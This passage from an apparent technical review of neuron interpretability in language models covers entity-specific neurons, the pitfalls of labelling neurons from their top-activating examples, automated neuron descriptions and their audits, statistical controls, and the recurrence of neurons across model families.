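- Japan and Empire of Japan

The researchers read the activations at the last word of the name, so these neurons may respond to that word rather than to the entity. But Mexico and New Mexico share their last word and have different top neurons, in different layers, so at least some of the neurons must depend on the words before it.

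Of the 200 top neurons, 198 are in the first six of the model's 28 layers. The other two correspond to "Power" and "Saw", which are also ordinary words.

### Do entity cells affect recall?

Yona and colleagues tested the neurons by changing their activations, which none of the other studies did for neurons that respond to individual names. They multiplied the activation by numbers from 1 down to −3 and scored the model's recall of facts on a scale where 1 is normal and 0 is about what the model would produce for an unknown name. A smaller change to a neuron for Obama left recall of facts about him just below normal, but multiplying its activation by −3 lowered recall to 0.12. Recall of facts about Donald Trump stayed at 0.996.

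This is a harsher test than switching a neuron off. At −3 the cell adds the opposite of its usual output at three times the strength, so the result shows that the cell can disrupt recall more clearly than it shows that recall needs the cell. By the researchers' automatic checks, 131 of the 200 cells caused a substantial loss for their own entity without disrupting the model in general:

| Kind of entity | Tested | Passed |
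|---|---|---|
| People | 48 | 26 |
| Places | 82 | 56 |
| Organizations | 6 | 4 |
| Other, mostly titles | 64 | 45 |

In a second experiment, Yona and colleagues tried to produce recall without the name. They replaced the name in a question with "X", as in "Who is the spouse of X?", and set the vector at "X" to an average over entities. They then activated the cell for the missing entity and checked whether the first token of a correct answer was among the model's five most likely next tokens. They used the 109 questions that the model could answer by this standard when the name was present. With the right cell activated, the model succeeded on 63.3% of them. With a cell for a different entity, or with the average vector alone, it succeeded on 1.8%.

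The gap is large, but the researchers acknowledge that they may have inflated the result by choosing the best of nine activation strengths for each entity, up to 200 times the normal shift. Activating one neuron was enough for 41 of the 79 entities that had at least one usable question. Activating up to five neurons added only one more entity.

The neurons also seem to respond to more than spelling. Most misspellings and rephrasings of "Barack Obama" had the same top neuron. "FBI" and its full form also shared a top neuron, as did "Paris" written in several scripts. A neuron for capital letters could not produce this pattern, because it would not distinguish Obama from Trump.

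Yona and colleagues did not measure the cells' precision and recall on ordinary text. Their interventions show that changing a cell affects one entity much more than another, but such a cell could still fire on unrelated words. It is therefore still unknown whether the Obama cell fires only on Obama.

### Entity cells in other models

The results were much weaker outside the Qwen family. The table starts from the same 200 entities for each model. The injection column counts cells that passed the first test and then raised the probability of the right answer enough to meet a fixed threshold. The last column shows how often a different form of a name led to the same top neuron.

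| Model | Passed the recall test | Also passed injection | Same neuron for other forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 | most, no overall figure |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 | 30% |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 | 30% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 | 50% |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 | 40% |

In Llama and Mistral, only 5 of the 200 candidates passed both tests. OLMo did better on injection, but in its Obama example, recall of facts about the comparison entity also fell. Qwen3-8B, though newer, gave less clear results than Qwen2.5. The Obama and Trump comparison was noisy for Qwen3-8B, so Yona and colleagues illustrated the effect with London and Paris, which separated more cleanly.

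Yona and colleagues suggest that differences in training data might explain why Qwen2.5 stands out. Their method ranks neurons one at a time, so it could also miss entities that a model represents with several neurons. That would fit the argument that a model knows more people than it has neurons. They found their clearest effects for popular entities. A rare surname is much less likely to have its own neuron, so a neuron that fired on rare and invented surnames would have to be detecting something more general than an entity.

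## Do the strongest examples and automatic descriptions show what a neuron responds to?

To label a neuron, researchers often run a large body of text through a model, sort the passages by the neuron's highest activation in each, and read the first ten or twenty. If those passages all contain surnames, they label it a surname neuron. The practice comes from research on images. Feucht and Bau trace it to a 2009 proposal by Dumitru Erhan to compute the input that activates a unit most strongly. Later work looked instead at the parts of real images that raised a unit's activation into the top 1% of its range.

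### The top of the range and the rest

Suppose a text of a million tokens contains 60,000 proper nouns, and a neuron fires on 40,000 tokens as follows:

| Activation | Tokens | Proper nouns among them |
|---|---|---|
| 8 to 10 | 100 | 100 (100%) |
| 4 to 8 | 3,900 | 3,120 (80%) |
| 1 to 4 | 36,000 | 7,200 (20%) |

The neuron's 100 strongest examples are all names, but 74% of its firing is on other tokens, and it does not fire on 83% of the names.

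A weak activation adds less to the residual stream than a strong one, because the activation multiplies the neuron's output weights, but weak activations are far more common. If the average activation in the three bands is 9, 5.5 and 2, the lowest band supplies about three quarters of what the neuron adds to the residual stream, and the top 100 tokens supply less than 1%. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) reports a similar imbalance in image models. The highest activations accounted for a very small part of a neuron's causal effect, and the inputs behind lower activations were often very different from those behind the highest.

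*Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) proposes assigning each concept a range of a neuron's activations instead of assigning each neuron one concept. The method computes the mean and standard deviation of a hidden-state coordinate over a concept's examples, then assigns the concept a band around that mean. A wider band covers more of the examples but also includes more unrelated inputs. If a neuron's values for plural nouns cluster in the middle of its range, a list of its strongest examples may contain no plural nouns.

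### The same unit on four corpora

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, tested whether a unit's apparent meaning stays the same when the text changes. They ran 624,712 sentences through an uncased BERT model and, for each sentence, kept the final-layer vector of the marker token that BERT places at the start. Their "neurons" are the 768 coordinates of that vector, not MLP neurons. The sentences came from Quora questions, Wikipedia passages in a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels.

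The strongest examples for coordinate 221 suggest a clear label within each dataset, but the labels all differ. In the Quora questions, the strongest examples are about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and others. In the question-answering passages, they begin with a date and report an event, such as Everton's talks about a new stadium. In the novels, they describe characters taking something out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat.

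All nine sentences that the paper prints for this coordinate also contain a proper noun. The examples can't establish that the coordinate responds to proper nouns unless we also know how many ordinary sentences in each source contain them.

To see how general the problem was, Bolukbasi and colleagues had pairs of annotators look for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether a set was the top ten for a coordinate, the top ten for a random direction or a random draw. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the top-ten sets for coordinates, 82% of those for random directions and 14% of the random draws. Coordinates averaged 2.5 different patterns each across the four sources. The sample was small, with published counts covering 25 top-ten sets for coordinates across all sources, so this average may depend on only a handful of coordinates.

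Bolukbasi and colleagues give three reasons for the illusion:

- The four sources occupy different regions of BERT's vector space, and a simple linear classifier can tell them apart. The furthest sentences in any direction therefore come from a different region for each source.
- Sentences with similar meanings lie close together. The ten furthest sentences in a direction often come from one such cluster and share a topic, even if the topic has nothing to do with the direction as a whole.
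- People see patterns that aren't there. Two annotators found patterns at a rate of under 0.6 per set, while another found 1.6.

Unusual sentences also make the strongest examples less representative. The 1% of Quora sentences furthest from the others took up 48% of all top-ten places, and one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 of the 768 coordinates. The illusion persisted, however, after the researchers removed that 1%.

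When the study used the whole range of activations instead of only the top, it also found patterns that held across corpora. The researchers divided each corpus into five equal groups by activation and checked whether a word's frequency rose or fell steadily across the groups. Chance alone would produce a steady trend in 1.7% of pairs of a coordinate and a word. Such trends appeared in 23% to 30% of pairs within a single corpus, but in only 1.9% in all four. That is still far more than chance would produce in all four, so some coordinates do track something general. But most of the trends in any one corpus were absent from at least one of the others.

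The danger may be smaller for MLP neurons than these results suggest. A sentence vector mixes everything in the sentence, whereas an MLP neuron has a separate value at each token and a nonlinearity that sets its coordinate apart from other directions. Bolukbasi and colleagues left tests on individual tokens to later work. The mistake can still happen at the token level, as with the Pythia neuron that seemed to respond to ice hockey players but turned out to respond to Canada.

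### Automatic descriptions

Reading examples by hand is slow, and a large model has hundreds of thousands of neurons. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, handed the work to GPT-4. They described all 307,200 MLP neurons of GPT-2 XL, the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, set out the procedure:

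1. Run 50,000 passages through GPT-2 XL and keep the 20 with the highest activations for the neuron.
2. Show these passages, with the activation at each token, to an "explainer" model, which writes a short description.
3. Give only the description and some other text to a "simulator" model, which predicts the neuron's activation at each token.
4. Score the description by the correlation between the predicted and the real activations.

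Suppose a simulator is given the description "plural nouns" and the text "The dogs chased two cats". On a scale from 0 to 10, it might predict activations of 0, 9, 0, 0 and 9 for the five words. If the neuron's real activations were 0, 10, 0, 0 and 7, the correlation would be high. If the neuron fired only on "dogs", the correlation would be much lower.

The researchers also used a stricter score, which replaces the neuron's real activations with the predicted ones and measures how much the model's output changes. Because this took a lot of compute, they mostly relied on correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

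The choice of text for step 3 strongly affects the score. Most neurons fire rarely, so a random sample may contain almost no firing to predict. Bills and colleagues therefore also scored descriptions on a mixture of top-activating and random passages. The mixture makes good scores easier to get, because a description of the strongest examples is tested largely on more of the strongest examples.

Even so, most descriptions scored poorly. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives the average score as 0.151 and notes that the most common scores in most layers were close to zero. A correlation of that size corresponds to about 2% of the variance. Scores were lower in later layers and in larger models. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, reports that over 1,000 neurons had descriptions scoring at least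 0.8, but describes most of these neurons as not very interesting. It also warns that even a high-scoring description could fail on unfamiliar kinds of text, since it only captures a correlation. Bolukbasi and colleagues had found the same weakness in descriptions written by people.

A score may be low because the neuron is polysemantic, the explainer missed a simple pattern, or the simulator misapplied a good description. An audit of the best descriptions tested whether high scores are easier to interpret.

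### An audit of the best descriptions

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) randomly sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 GPT-2 XL neuron descriptions that had scored at least 0.8. Those 1,700 are roughly the top 0.6% of descriptions.

For each description, the researchers built two sets of test sentences. The first set was meant to find members of the category on which the neuron doesn't fire. They had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the description and put each in a sentence. The second set was meant to find strings outside the category on which the neuron does fire. They searched a large corpus for strings on which the neuron fired and had GPT-3.5 judge whether each one fit the description. They checked the sentences by hand and found over 95% of them valid.

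On average, the neurons fired on 64% of the strings that fitted their descriptions, and 50% of the strings on which they fired fitted. In the sense used so far, that is a recall of 0.64 and a precision of 0.50. (Huang and colleagues use the two names the other way round, because they treat the description as the prediction and the neuron as the truth.) The mean F1 was 0.56, compared with zero when they paired descriptions with random neurons, so the descriptions do carry real information. Some of their errors are striking:

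| Description | Fires | Stays silent | Also fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days of the week | "Wednesday" | "Thursday" | in a sentence about Philadelphia |
| Four-digit years | "1959" | "2003" | in a sentence about revamping a website |
| Proper names, specifically of mathematicians, scientists and artists | "Einstein" | "Stephen Hawking" | in a sentence about a software engineer |

The last neuron is the most relevant to proper nouns. Its label describes a class of names, but the neuron doesn't fire on the name of one of the best-known scientists, and it does fire in a sentence that contains no name. It may respond to something broader, such as science and creative work, including a few famous names.

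The test may be somewhat harsh because it counts any activation above zero as firing. If a neuron reached 10 on years and 0.1 on a fragment of "revamp", the test would count the 0.1 as an error. A higher threshold would probably have raised precision and lowered recall.

Huang and colleagues use an example to explain how such descriptions could have scored above 0.8. A neuron fires only on "2000" but is described as "2000 and 2001". The original score used five passages with top activations and five random ones, so the error shows up only if a random passage contains "2001". If one passage in 1,000 does, the chance of catching the error is about 0.5%, and the description will almost always get a perfect score. The same argument applies to a neuron that responds to a few surnames but is labelled "proper nouns", though random passages would expose that error more often because names are more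 common.

Among the 300 neurons, the GPT-4 score and the new F1 had a correlation of −0.1, so a researcher can't use the score to pick out the reliable descriptions among the highest-scoring ones. The score may still be useful over a wider range, because all 300 descriptions scored above 0.8 and correlations within such a narrow band tend to be weak.

### Do the descriptions identify neurons that the model uses?

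The audit also tested whether neurons chosen by their descriptions carry the described concept in the model's computation. The model completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. The researchers reran this prompt but gave the chosen neurons the values they take on "The year after 2000 is". If those neurons carry the year, the model should now answer 2001. Other tasks involved verb tense, unit conversion, and the capitals of countries.

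They gathered neurons whose descriptions named the same broad concept, such as numbers or locations, and swapped increasing shares of a layer in three orders. Neurons with the highest GPT-4 scores for the concept had about as much effect as neurons chosen at random, except for numbers, where they had somewhat more. Neurons whose activations were high on the relevant tokens and low on other tokens in the test prompts had far more effect. In the first layer, the top 20% by this measure accounted for 80% of the effect.

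The comparison favors the last group because the researchers chose it using the test prompts, while the GPT-4 descriptions came from general text. Still, descriptions that did no better than random choice are poor guides to where a model stores a concept. The researchers found no task in which changing a single neuron was enough.

Part of the difficulty is that the descriptions are ambiguous. More than 30% of the GPT-2 XL descriptions contain the words "related to", and many are worded like "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods". Huang and colleagues ask whether that description covers question marks. It is equally unclear whether "proper names, specifically of scientists" covers "Boston". A rule such as "tokens tagged PROPN" may fit the neuron worse, but everyone can agree on when it fails.

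### Newer describers

Choi and colleagues, at the research organization Transluce, described all 458,752 MLP neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a newer model with gated MLPs. Its neurons can activate positively or negatively, so they collected separate top examples for each sign. One neuron has strongly negative activations on places in the Pacific Northwest and strongly positive activations on the word "east" or "eastern", as in "eastern Sierra".

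Their main improvement was to generate many descriptions and keep the best. For each neuron and sign, an explainer model wrote 25 candidates, and a simulator trained for the purpose scored them on held-out text. The candidates could vary enormously. For one neuron in the last layer, an early version of the explainer produced these among others:

| Candidate description | Score |
|---|---|
| Word fragments such as "ab", "stab", "LAB" and "CAB" | 0.86 |
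| Tokens with specific capital letters, especially "A" and "B" | 0.28 |
| Mentions of stability, reliability or quality | 0.08 |
| Terms related to technical information or official documents | 0.01 |

This neuron seems to respond to a spelling pattern that includes "stable". A researcher who saw only the second description would have classified it as a neuron for capital letters, and one who saw only the third would have classified it as a neuron for a topic.

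On 100 random neurons, the automatic descriptions scored 0.61 on average and a human expert's scored 0.55. With a general-purpose simulator instead of the trained one, the scores fell to 0.38 and 0.34. The automatic descriptions still scored higher, but the scores evidently depend heavily on the simulator. The expert also tried only about three descriptions per neuron, so the automatic descriptions' advantage may come partly from a larger number of attempts.

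The scores of 0.151 and 0.61 are not directly comparable because the two projects used different models, texts and simulators. Choi and colleagues scored their descriptions on 20 top-activating passages and only 5 random ones, and they acknowledge that the results do not represent a neuron's full range. When they used the descriptions to study the model's mistakes, they found "bible" neurons that were active on text unrelated to the Bible. They conclude that useful descriptions must predict in which related contexts a neuron stays inactive, and they call for scores that measure this.

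The whole job cost about $21,000, or less than five cents per neuron. Descriptions this cheap accumulate quickly, and they can disagree. Neuronpedia has two descriptions of one unit in GPT-2 Small. GPT-4 Turbo described it as responding to words that indicate personal names or locations, and GPT-5 to a specific basketball player and to repeated numerals. Neither description has a score, so a reader who searched the site for name detectors could not tell which to believe.

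### Scores that miss a wrong label

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) asks which scores can tell a correct label from one that is too narrow or too broad. Its smallest example has six pictures, showing two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and a neuron that fires on the dogs and the cat, so the correct label is "pet". "Animal" scores as well as "pet" if the score checks only whether the pictures the neuron fires on fit the label, and "dog" scores as well as "pet" if it checks only whether the neuron fires on every picture that fits the label. Intersection over union gives 1 to "pet", 0.67 to "dog" and 0.5 to "animal".

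When people are shown a neuron's strongest examples and asked whether a label fits, they can only judge whether it covers those examples, not whether it is too broad. "Nouns" would pass for a neuron that responds to plural nouns, and "capitalized words" would pass for one that responds to names.

Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two general tests. The missing labels test starts from a correct label and removes half of its positives at random, which makes the label too narrow. The extra labels test makes the label too broad. A sound score should fall in both cases. The table applies the idea to the invented "narrow" neuron from earlier, which fires on 3,000 of 6,000 proper nouns and on 1,000 of 94,000 other tokens. In the last column, 6,000 random other tokens count as proper nouns.

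| Score | Correct labels | Half the labels missing | 6,000 extra labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.77 |
| Recall | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| Difference of class means | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| Correlation | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| F1 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.38 |

Precision rises slightly when the label becomes too broad, and recall does not change when the label becomes too narrow. The difference of class means barely changes when half of the names lose their labels, because there are only 1,500 unlabelled firings among 97,000 negatives. This difference is therefore a risky measure of how well a label fits, although it worked well for shortlisting neurons in the Pythia study.

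Five of the 18 scores that Oikarinen and colleagues tried on image and language models passed both tests: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, intersection over union, and the area under the precision–recall curve. Correlation passed on unbiased samples but failed on a mixture of top and random passages. The main fault in the GPT-2 XL scores was therefore the sampling, as the "2001" example suggests. Passing is only a minimum requirement, since F1 passes both tests and the capital-letter neuron described earlier still had an F1 of 0.71 for proper nouns.

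### What a label such as "plural nouns" should pass

A label needs to be based on a sample from the whole range of activations. One way is to divide the range into bands, draw perhaps 50 tokens from each, and weight each band's share of plural nouns by the total number of tokens in that band. This takes little work for GPT-2 XL, because OpenAI's released data include samples from several activation levels and a random sample for every neuron, according to a copy of its documentation on Ecosyste.ms. For a gated neuron, the bands have to cover both positive and negative activations. If 100 tokens drawn at random from those a neuron fires on are all plural nouns, then other tokens probably make up less than 3% of the tokens it fires on. The 20 strongest examples can't support this estimate, even if all are plural nouns, because they aren't a random sample.

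The label should also hold on a second corpus of a different kind, with its wording and the firing threshold fixed beforehand. A neuron's top examples in one corpus may activate it much less strongly than those in another, and setting a new threshold for each corpus, such as its own top 1%, would hide this difference. In the BERT study, the activation ranges of a coordinate's top ten sentences overlapped for only 38% of pairs of corpora.

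Neither check reveals which plural nouns the neuron does not fire on. Finding them requires a list of plural nouns compiled without reference to the neuron, from a tagged corpus or a dictionary, that includes rare words and irregular forms. Sorting the misses by kind can then show whether the neuron fails to fire on a whole subclass, as the Pythia verb neuron did with passives. If a neuron fires on "dogs" and "activities" but not on "children" or "mice", "plural nouns ending in -s" is a better label than "plural nouns". If it also fires on "recalls" and "physics", it may be responding to the ending alone.

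## Could the selectivity be an artefact of word identity, chance or the choice of directions?

A label such as "plural nouns" can hold on new text, across the whole range of a neuron's activations, and still be misleading for any of three reasons, each of which needs its own control. The neuron may respond to particular words that happen to be plural nouns. It may be the one neuron, out of tens of thousands, that fits the label best by chance. Or a random mixture of neurons might fit the label just as well, in which case the selectivity isn't particular to that neuron.

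### Random labels for words

Durrani and colleagues measured the "selectivity" of their BERT probes with control tasks, which Hewitt and Liang introduced in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). A control task gives each word a random label that stays the same in every sentence, so "dogs" might always have label 17. A probe can predict these labels only by memorizing words. If it reaches 97% accuracy on part-of-speech tags and 90% on random labels, memorization could account for most of its accuracy on the tags.

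A one-neuron probe can't memorize a vocabulary, but the model could have, by learning input weights that respond to many plural nouns individually. A researcher could test for this by drawing a random set of words that matches the plural nouns in number and total frequency, then finding the neuron that best tracks that set. If the best neuron for plural nouns scores far higher, it must be responding to something that plural nouns have in common.

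This control is much harder to pass for small categories such as negation, because a model may well have a neuron that detects two random words, while any neuron is unlikely to track thousands of them well.

Even a neuron that passes may respond only to the form of each word, regardless of the sentence, so a researcher also needs to test it on words that occur both inside and outside the category, such as "states".

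### Categories that the embedding already separates

In an MIT master's thesis on GPT-2, *Understanding Concept Representations and their Transformations in Transformer Models*, Kearney (2023) tried to control for word identity. For each of 12 labels, he drew 5,000 tokens that had the label and 5,000 that did not from the Brown corpus, a standard collection of American English. He matched the two groups for token and position "where possible". He then set a threshold on half of the examples and measured accuracy on the other half. Because the two groups were the same size, guessing would score 0.5.

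He multiplied each neuron's input weights by the hidden state (the residual stream, or what a block adds to it) at several points in the neuron's own layer, rather than recording the neuron's activations. He then reported the accuracy of the neuron that best separated the two groups. The table shows this accuracy on the embedding, before any attention or MLP block has run, and the highest accuracy anywhere in the model.

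| Label | On the embedding | Highest anywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Plural noun | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Past-tense verb | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Adjective | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Adverb | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Inside a noun phrase | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| Repeated token | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| Direct object | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Root of the sentence | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Noun subject | 0.50 | 0.65 |

The matching worked where the embedding scores 0.50. Both groups contained the same tokens, so their embeddings could not distinguish them. The matching evidently failed for plural nouns, because few words are plural nouns in some sentences and something else in others. Almost all of the 0.91 is therefore available from the word alone, and none of the later layers improves on it. A plural neuron in this model might only detect a property that each word's embedding already contains.

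Even a neuron that responded only to word identity would be doing more than matching a memorized list. Its input weights are a single direction, and one direction can fit an arbitrary list only if the list is short compared with the number of dimensions. The neuron can therefore separate thousands of plural nouns from other words only if the plural nouns' embeddings have something in common. The model has probably learned plurality as a property of words, but the score is not evidence that it recognizes plurals from context.

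Word identity doesn't help to pick out noun subjects, and the highest accuracy for them among the six kinds of direction that Kearney tried is 0.66, with output weights. His method can find features that depend on context, since it reaches 0.94 for repeated tokens. Word order may partly explain the lower accuracy for subjects. An English subject usually comes before its verb, and GPT-2 processes each token without access to later ones, so at "dogs" in "dogs chase cats" it has no verb to confirm that "dogs" is the subject. At "cats" the verb is available, which fits the higher accuracy of 0.75 for direct objects.

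None of the 12 labels is for proper nouns. Most names are proper nouns in every context, so they would probably behave like plural nouns and score highly on the embedding. Ambiguous words such as "Rose" would again be more informative.

### How good is the best of 98,304 useless neurons?

Researchers often call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5% of the time (p < 0.05). If none of the 98,304 neurons in the medium-sized GPT-2 had any connection with a category, about 4,900 of them would still pass this test. Testing every neuron against 300 unrelated labels would produce almost 1.5 million false matches.

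False matches look stronger in smaller samples. The table gives the highest correlation you would typically find among 98,304 unrelated neurons if the examples were independent and the activations roughly followed a bell curve.

| Independent examples | Best correlation by chance |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.43 |
| 1,000 | 0.14 |
| 10,000 | 0.045 |
| 100,000 | 0.014 |

Neurons that rarely fire can do better than this by chance. In a sample of 100 tokens with five names, a neuron that fires on two tokens at random has a 1 in 495 chance of firing only on names. Among 98,304 such neurons, about 200 would have perfect precision.

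Chance can't produce a high score on a large sample, but a sample may be smaller than it looks. The same word tends to produce similar activations each time it occurs, so 100,000 tokens that include only 100 different names provide closer to 100 examples of names than thousands. Wu and colleagues' experiments on numbers had only 40 distinct examples. Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 neurons, and the best of that many unrelated neurons would reach a correlation of nearly 0.7 on 40 examples, about as high as the lowest correlation they reported. Their result is still credible because their correlations come from held-out numbers.

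### Held-out tests and corrections

Testing on new examples is the simplest way to avoid mistaking a chance result for selectivity. The neuron that reached 0.43 on 100 examples by chance would fall to about zero on the next 100. The new examples should also contain different words. If "Lopez" appears in both halves of the data, it raises the score of a neuron that detects only "Lopez" in both, so a test for a category should keep all occurrences of a word in the same half.

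Kearney set his thresholds on one half of the data but appears to have picked the best direction by its accuracy on the other half. This matters little with 5,000 test examples, because the best of 3,000 or 4,000 uninformative directions would reach only about 0.525. His scores of 0.52 and 0.53 for noun subjects in the first layer are therefore no better than chance, but chance can't explain the 0.87 for adjectives.

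A researcher can also make the significance test stricter. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which gives about 0.0000005 for 98,304 neurons and makes even one false hit unlikely. If a few errors are tolerable, as in a catalogue of neurons, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of false entries. If 1,000 neurons have p-values below 0.0005, chance would account for about 49 of them, or 5% of the catalogue.

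Neither correction measures how selective a neuron is. On 100,000 independent examples, a correlation of 0.016 would pass the Bonferroni test, although the category would explain less than 0.03% of the neuron's variance. The large samples common in this field make significance easy to reach, so the size of the score on held-out words matters much more.

### Six sets of directions

Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators found patterns in random directions of BERT's sentence vectors as often as in individual coordinates. If the same were true of MLP neurons, a neuron's high score for adjectives would be real, but it would not be evidence that neurons are more meaningful than random directions.

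Kearney compared six sets of directions on the same hidden states. Two sets are the input weights and the output weights of a layer's neurons. A third is the hidden state's coordinates, which many of the BERT studies called neurons. The other three are the singular vectors of the input weights, the output weights and the hidden states, which are perpendicular directions that capture as much of the variation in each as possible. The table shows the best direction of each kind in layer 3, after the MLP's output is added to the residual stream.

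| Directions | Number per dimension | Adjectives | Plural nouns | Direct objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input weights | 4 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| Output weights | 4 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Coordinates of the hidden state | 1 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| Singular vectors of input weights | 1 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Singular vectors of output weights | 1 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Singular vectors of hidden states | 1 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.57 |

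The input weights did best for most labels in most layers. This result supports the argument that σ makes the neurons a privileged basis, and suggests that studies of hidden-state coordinates underestimate how well a single MLP neuron can track a grammatical category.

GPT-2 has four MLP neurons per layer for every dimension of the hidden state, so the input weights had four times as many chances to produce the best score as the coordinates did. This can't explain the whole gap, because there are as many output weights as input weights, and the best output weight scored only 0.74 for adjectives. If each set's directions were scattered at random, having four times as many would raise the best score from 0.71 to only about 0.73. Testing an equal number of random directions would have checked this directly, but Kearney included none.

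The output weights came second even though no nonlinearity follows them. He attributes this to the many neurons in GPT-2 that write along almost the same line that they read. Some write in the opposite direction and so erase what they have read, while others reinforce it. The erasing neurons resemble the OPT detectors that suppress the tokens that trigger them.

The comparison also leaves out σ and the bias, which limits what it shows about neurons. If the best threshold for adjectives lies where GELU's output is close to zero, the input weights can separate adjectives from other words even though the neuron hardly fires on either. It also isn't clear which model the scores describe. The text names GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers, but the tables cover 12, the number in GPT-2 small.

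### Neurons that recur in five GPT-2 models

If a neuron's selectivity were an accident of one training run, a second run should not reproduce it. The excess correlation that Gurnee and colleagues used to find recurring neurons in their five GPT-2 models tests this. For neuron i of the first model, it is

excess(i) = average over the four models of [best ρ with a neuron − best ρ with a random mixture]

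where ρ is the Pearson correlation. To get the random mixtures, they multiplied all the activations in a layer by a random matrix, which has roughly the effect of rotating them. If neurons were no more special than other directions, a mixture would match about as well as a neuron, and the excess would be close to zero. Each layer has as many mixtures as neurons, so the size of the search doesn't favour either side.

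The baseline is a stronger control than the comparison of six sets of directions because it tests random directions and uses the neurons' actual activations, including σ and the bias.

The 1,253 neurons with an excess above 0.5 make up about 1.3% of the medium-sized model. The share was almost the same in the 160-million-parameter Pythia (1.26%) but much higher in the smallest GPT-2 (4.16%). Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the 0.5 threshold is arbitrary, but the matches are fairly consistent. The best and worst of a recurring neuron's four correlations differed by only 0.105 on average, and matching neurons tended to be at a similar depth in their models.

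Recurring neurons also tend to have large weights and a strongly negative bias, so they are inactive on most tokens and occasionally activate strongly, which is how a neuron for a single category should behave. For most other neurons, the values before σ roughly follow a bell curve, as expected from a sum of many unrelated influences.

But some recurring neurons do not respond to linguistic categories. Gurnee and colleagues counted 105 that fire on the marker at the beginning of a text, and others respond to a token's position, whatever the token is. A selective neuron may also exist in only one of the models, so the low percentage of recurring neurons does not mean that all the others are unselective.

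The experiment deliberately favoured recurrence by using five models with the same architecture and training data. The results for the smallest GPT-2 also raised the question of whether recurring neurons become rarer as models grow, which Gurnee and colleagues could not answer with models of a few hundred million parameters.

### Recurrence across model families

Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, studied recurrence in much larger models. They compared pairs of similarly sized models from four families (GPT-2, OPT, Pythia and Qwen2.5), with sizes ranging from about 100 million to 30 billion parameters. They ran about 10 million tokens of the Pile, a public collection of English text and code, through each pair. Two neurons counted as a match, or "Rosetta neurons", if each was the other's most correlated neuron in the other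 model.

Different model families split text into different tokens, so the researchers cut the text only where both models had a token boundary and averaged each neuron's activations within each piece. If one model has "Harvard" as a single token and the other has "Har" and "vard", the comparison uses the second model's average over "Har" and "vard". A neuron that fires only on the last token of a name would therefore look weaker in the model that splits the name.

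The number of recurring neurons follows a power law,

R = c N^α

where N is the average number of neurons in the two models and α is between about 0.5 and 0.7. A tenfold increase in N multiplies the number of recurring neurons by between 3 and 5, so their share of all neurons falls by half or more. This fits the difference between the two sizes of GPT-2.

The method sets no minimum correlation, so it might seem likely to find many meaningless pairs. Dravid and colleagues checked this with two baselines:

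- They ran the same procedure on untrained networks with random weights. It found very few matches, and the number did not grow systematically with model size.
- They took trained models and shuffled one model's activations across positions in the text. Each neuron kept the same set of values, but the values no longer lined up with the same words in the other model. Only about 20 to 100 matches remained.

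The untrained networks show that the architecture and the larger number of candidates in bigger models don't produce the trend by themselves. The shuffled activations show that the statistics of individual neurons, such as how rarely they fire, don't produce it alone either. Matches therefore depend on what the models have learned about the same text.

The counts for Qwen2.5 may be too low. Its MLPs are gated, and the sign of a gated neuron's activation is arbitrary, so two neurons with the same function could have a correlation of −0.9. A search for the highest correlation would miss such a pair. The paper's definition of a neuron also uses the formula for an ungated MLP, so it doesn't specify which of a gated neuron's values to compare.

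### Do recurring neurons become more selective?

Dravid and colleagues report that recurring neurons become more selective as language models grow, while other neurons do not. For language models, their measure of selectivity is based on how a neuron affects the model's output, not on what makes it fire. They compared each neuron's output weights with the unembedding vector of every token in the vocabulary and calculated the excess kurtosis of the results, which is high when a neuron strongly affects a few tokens and hardly affects the rest. A neuron can promote one set of tokens and fire on another, so the result is only indirect evidence that recurring neurons respond to narrower categories in larger models.

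Their evidence about what makes neurons fire comes from the 20 contexts that activate each neuron most. In larger Pythia models, more of these contexts came from code and mathematics, relative to how common such text is in the data, and fewer came from ordinary prose and conversation. Random samples of non-recurring neurons showed no such shift. All the Pythia models were trained on the same data, so the extra neurons in larger models seem increasingly to respond to specialized subjects.

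Dravid and colleagues explain these trends with a model of limited capacity. They rank features by importance and assume that the feature of rank r has importance proportional to r^−β, with β above 1. The network can devote a neuron to a feature or mix several features together. Separating a feature that is badly mixed reduces prediction error considerably, but purifying one that is already nearly clean gains little. The best allocation gives the feature of rank r a ratio of signal to interference of

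s(r) = (r₀ / r)^β − 1

up to a cutoff rank r₀, and zero beyond it. The cutoff grows in proportion to N^(1/β), more slowly than the number of neurons. The measured exponents of 0.5 to 0.7 correspond to a β of roughly 1.4 to 2. As the network grows, the features below the cutoff become cleaner, and less important ones cross it.
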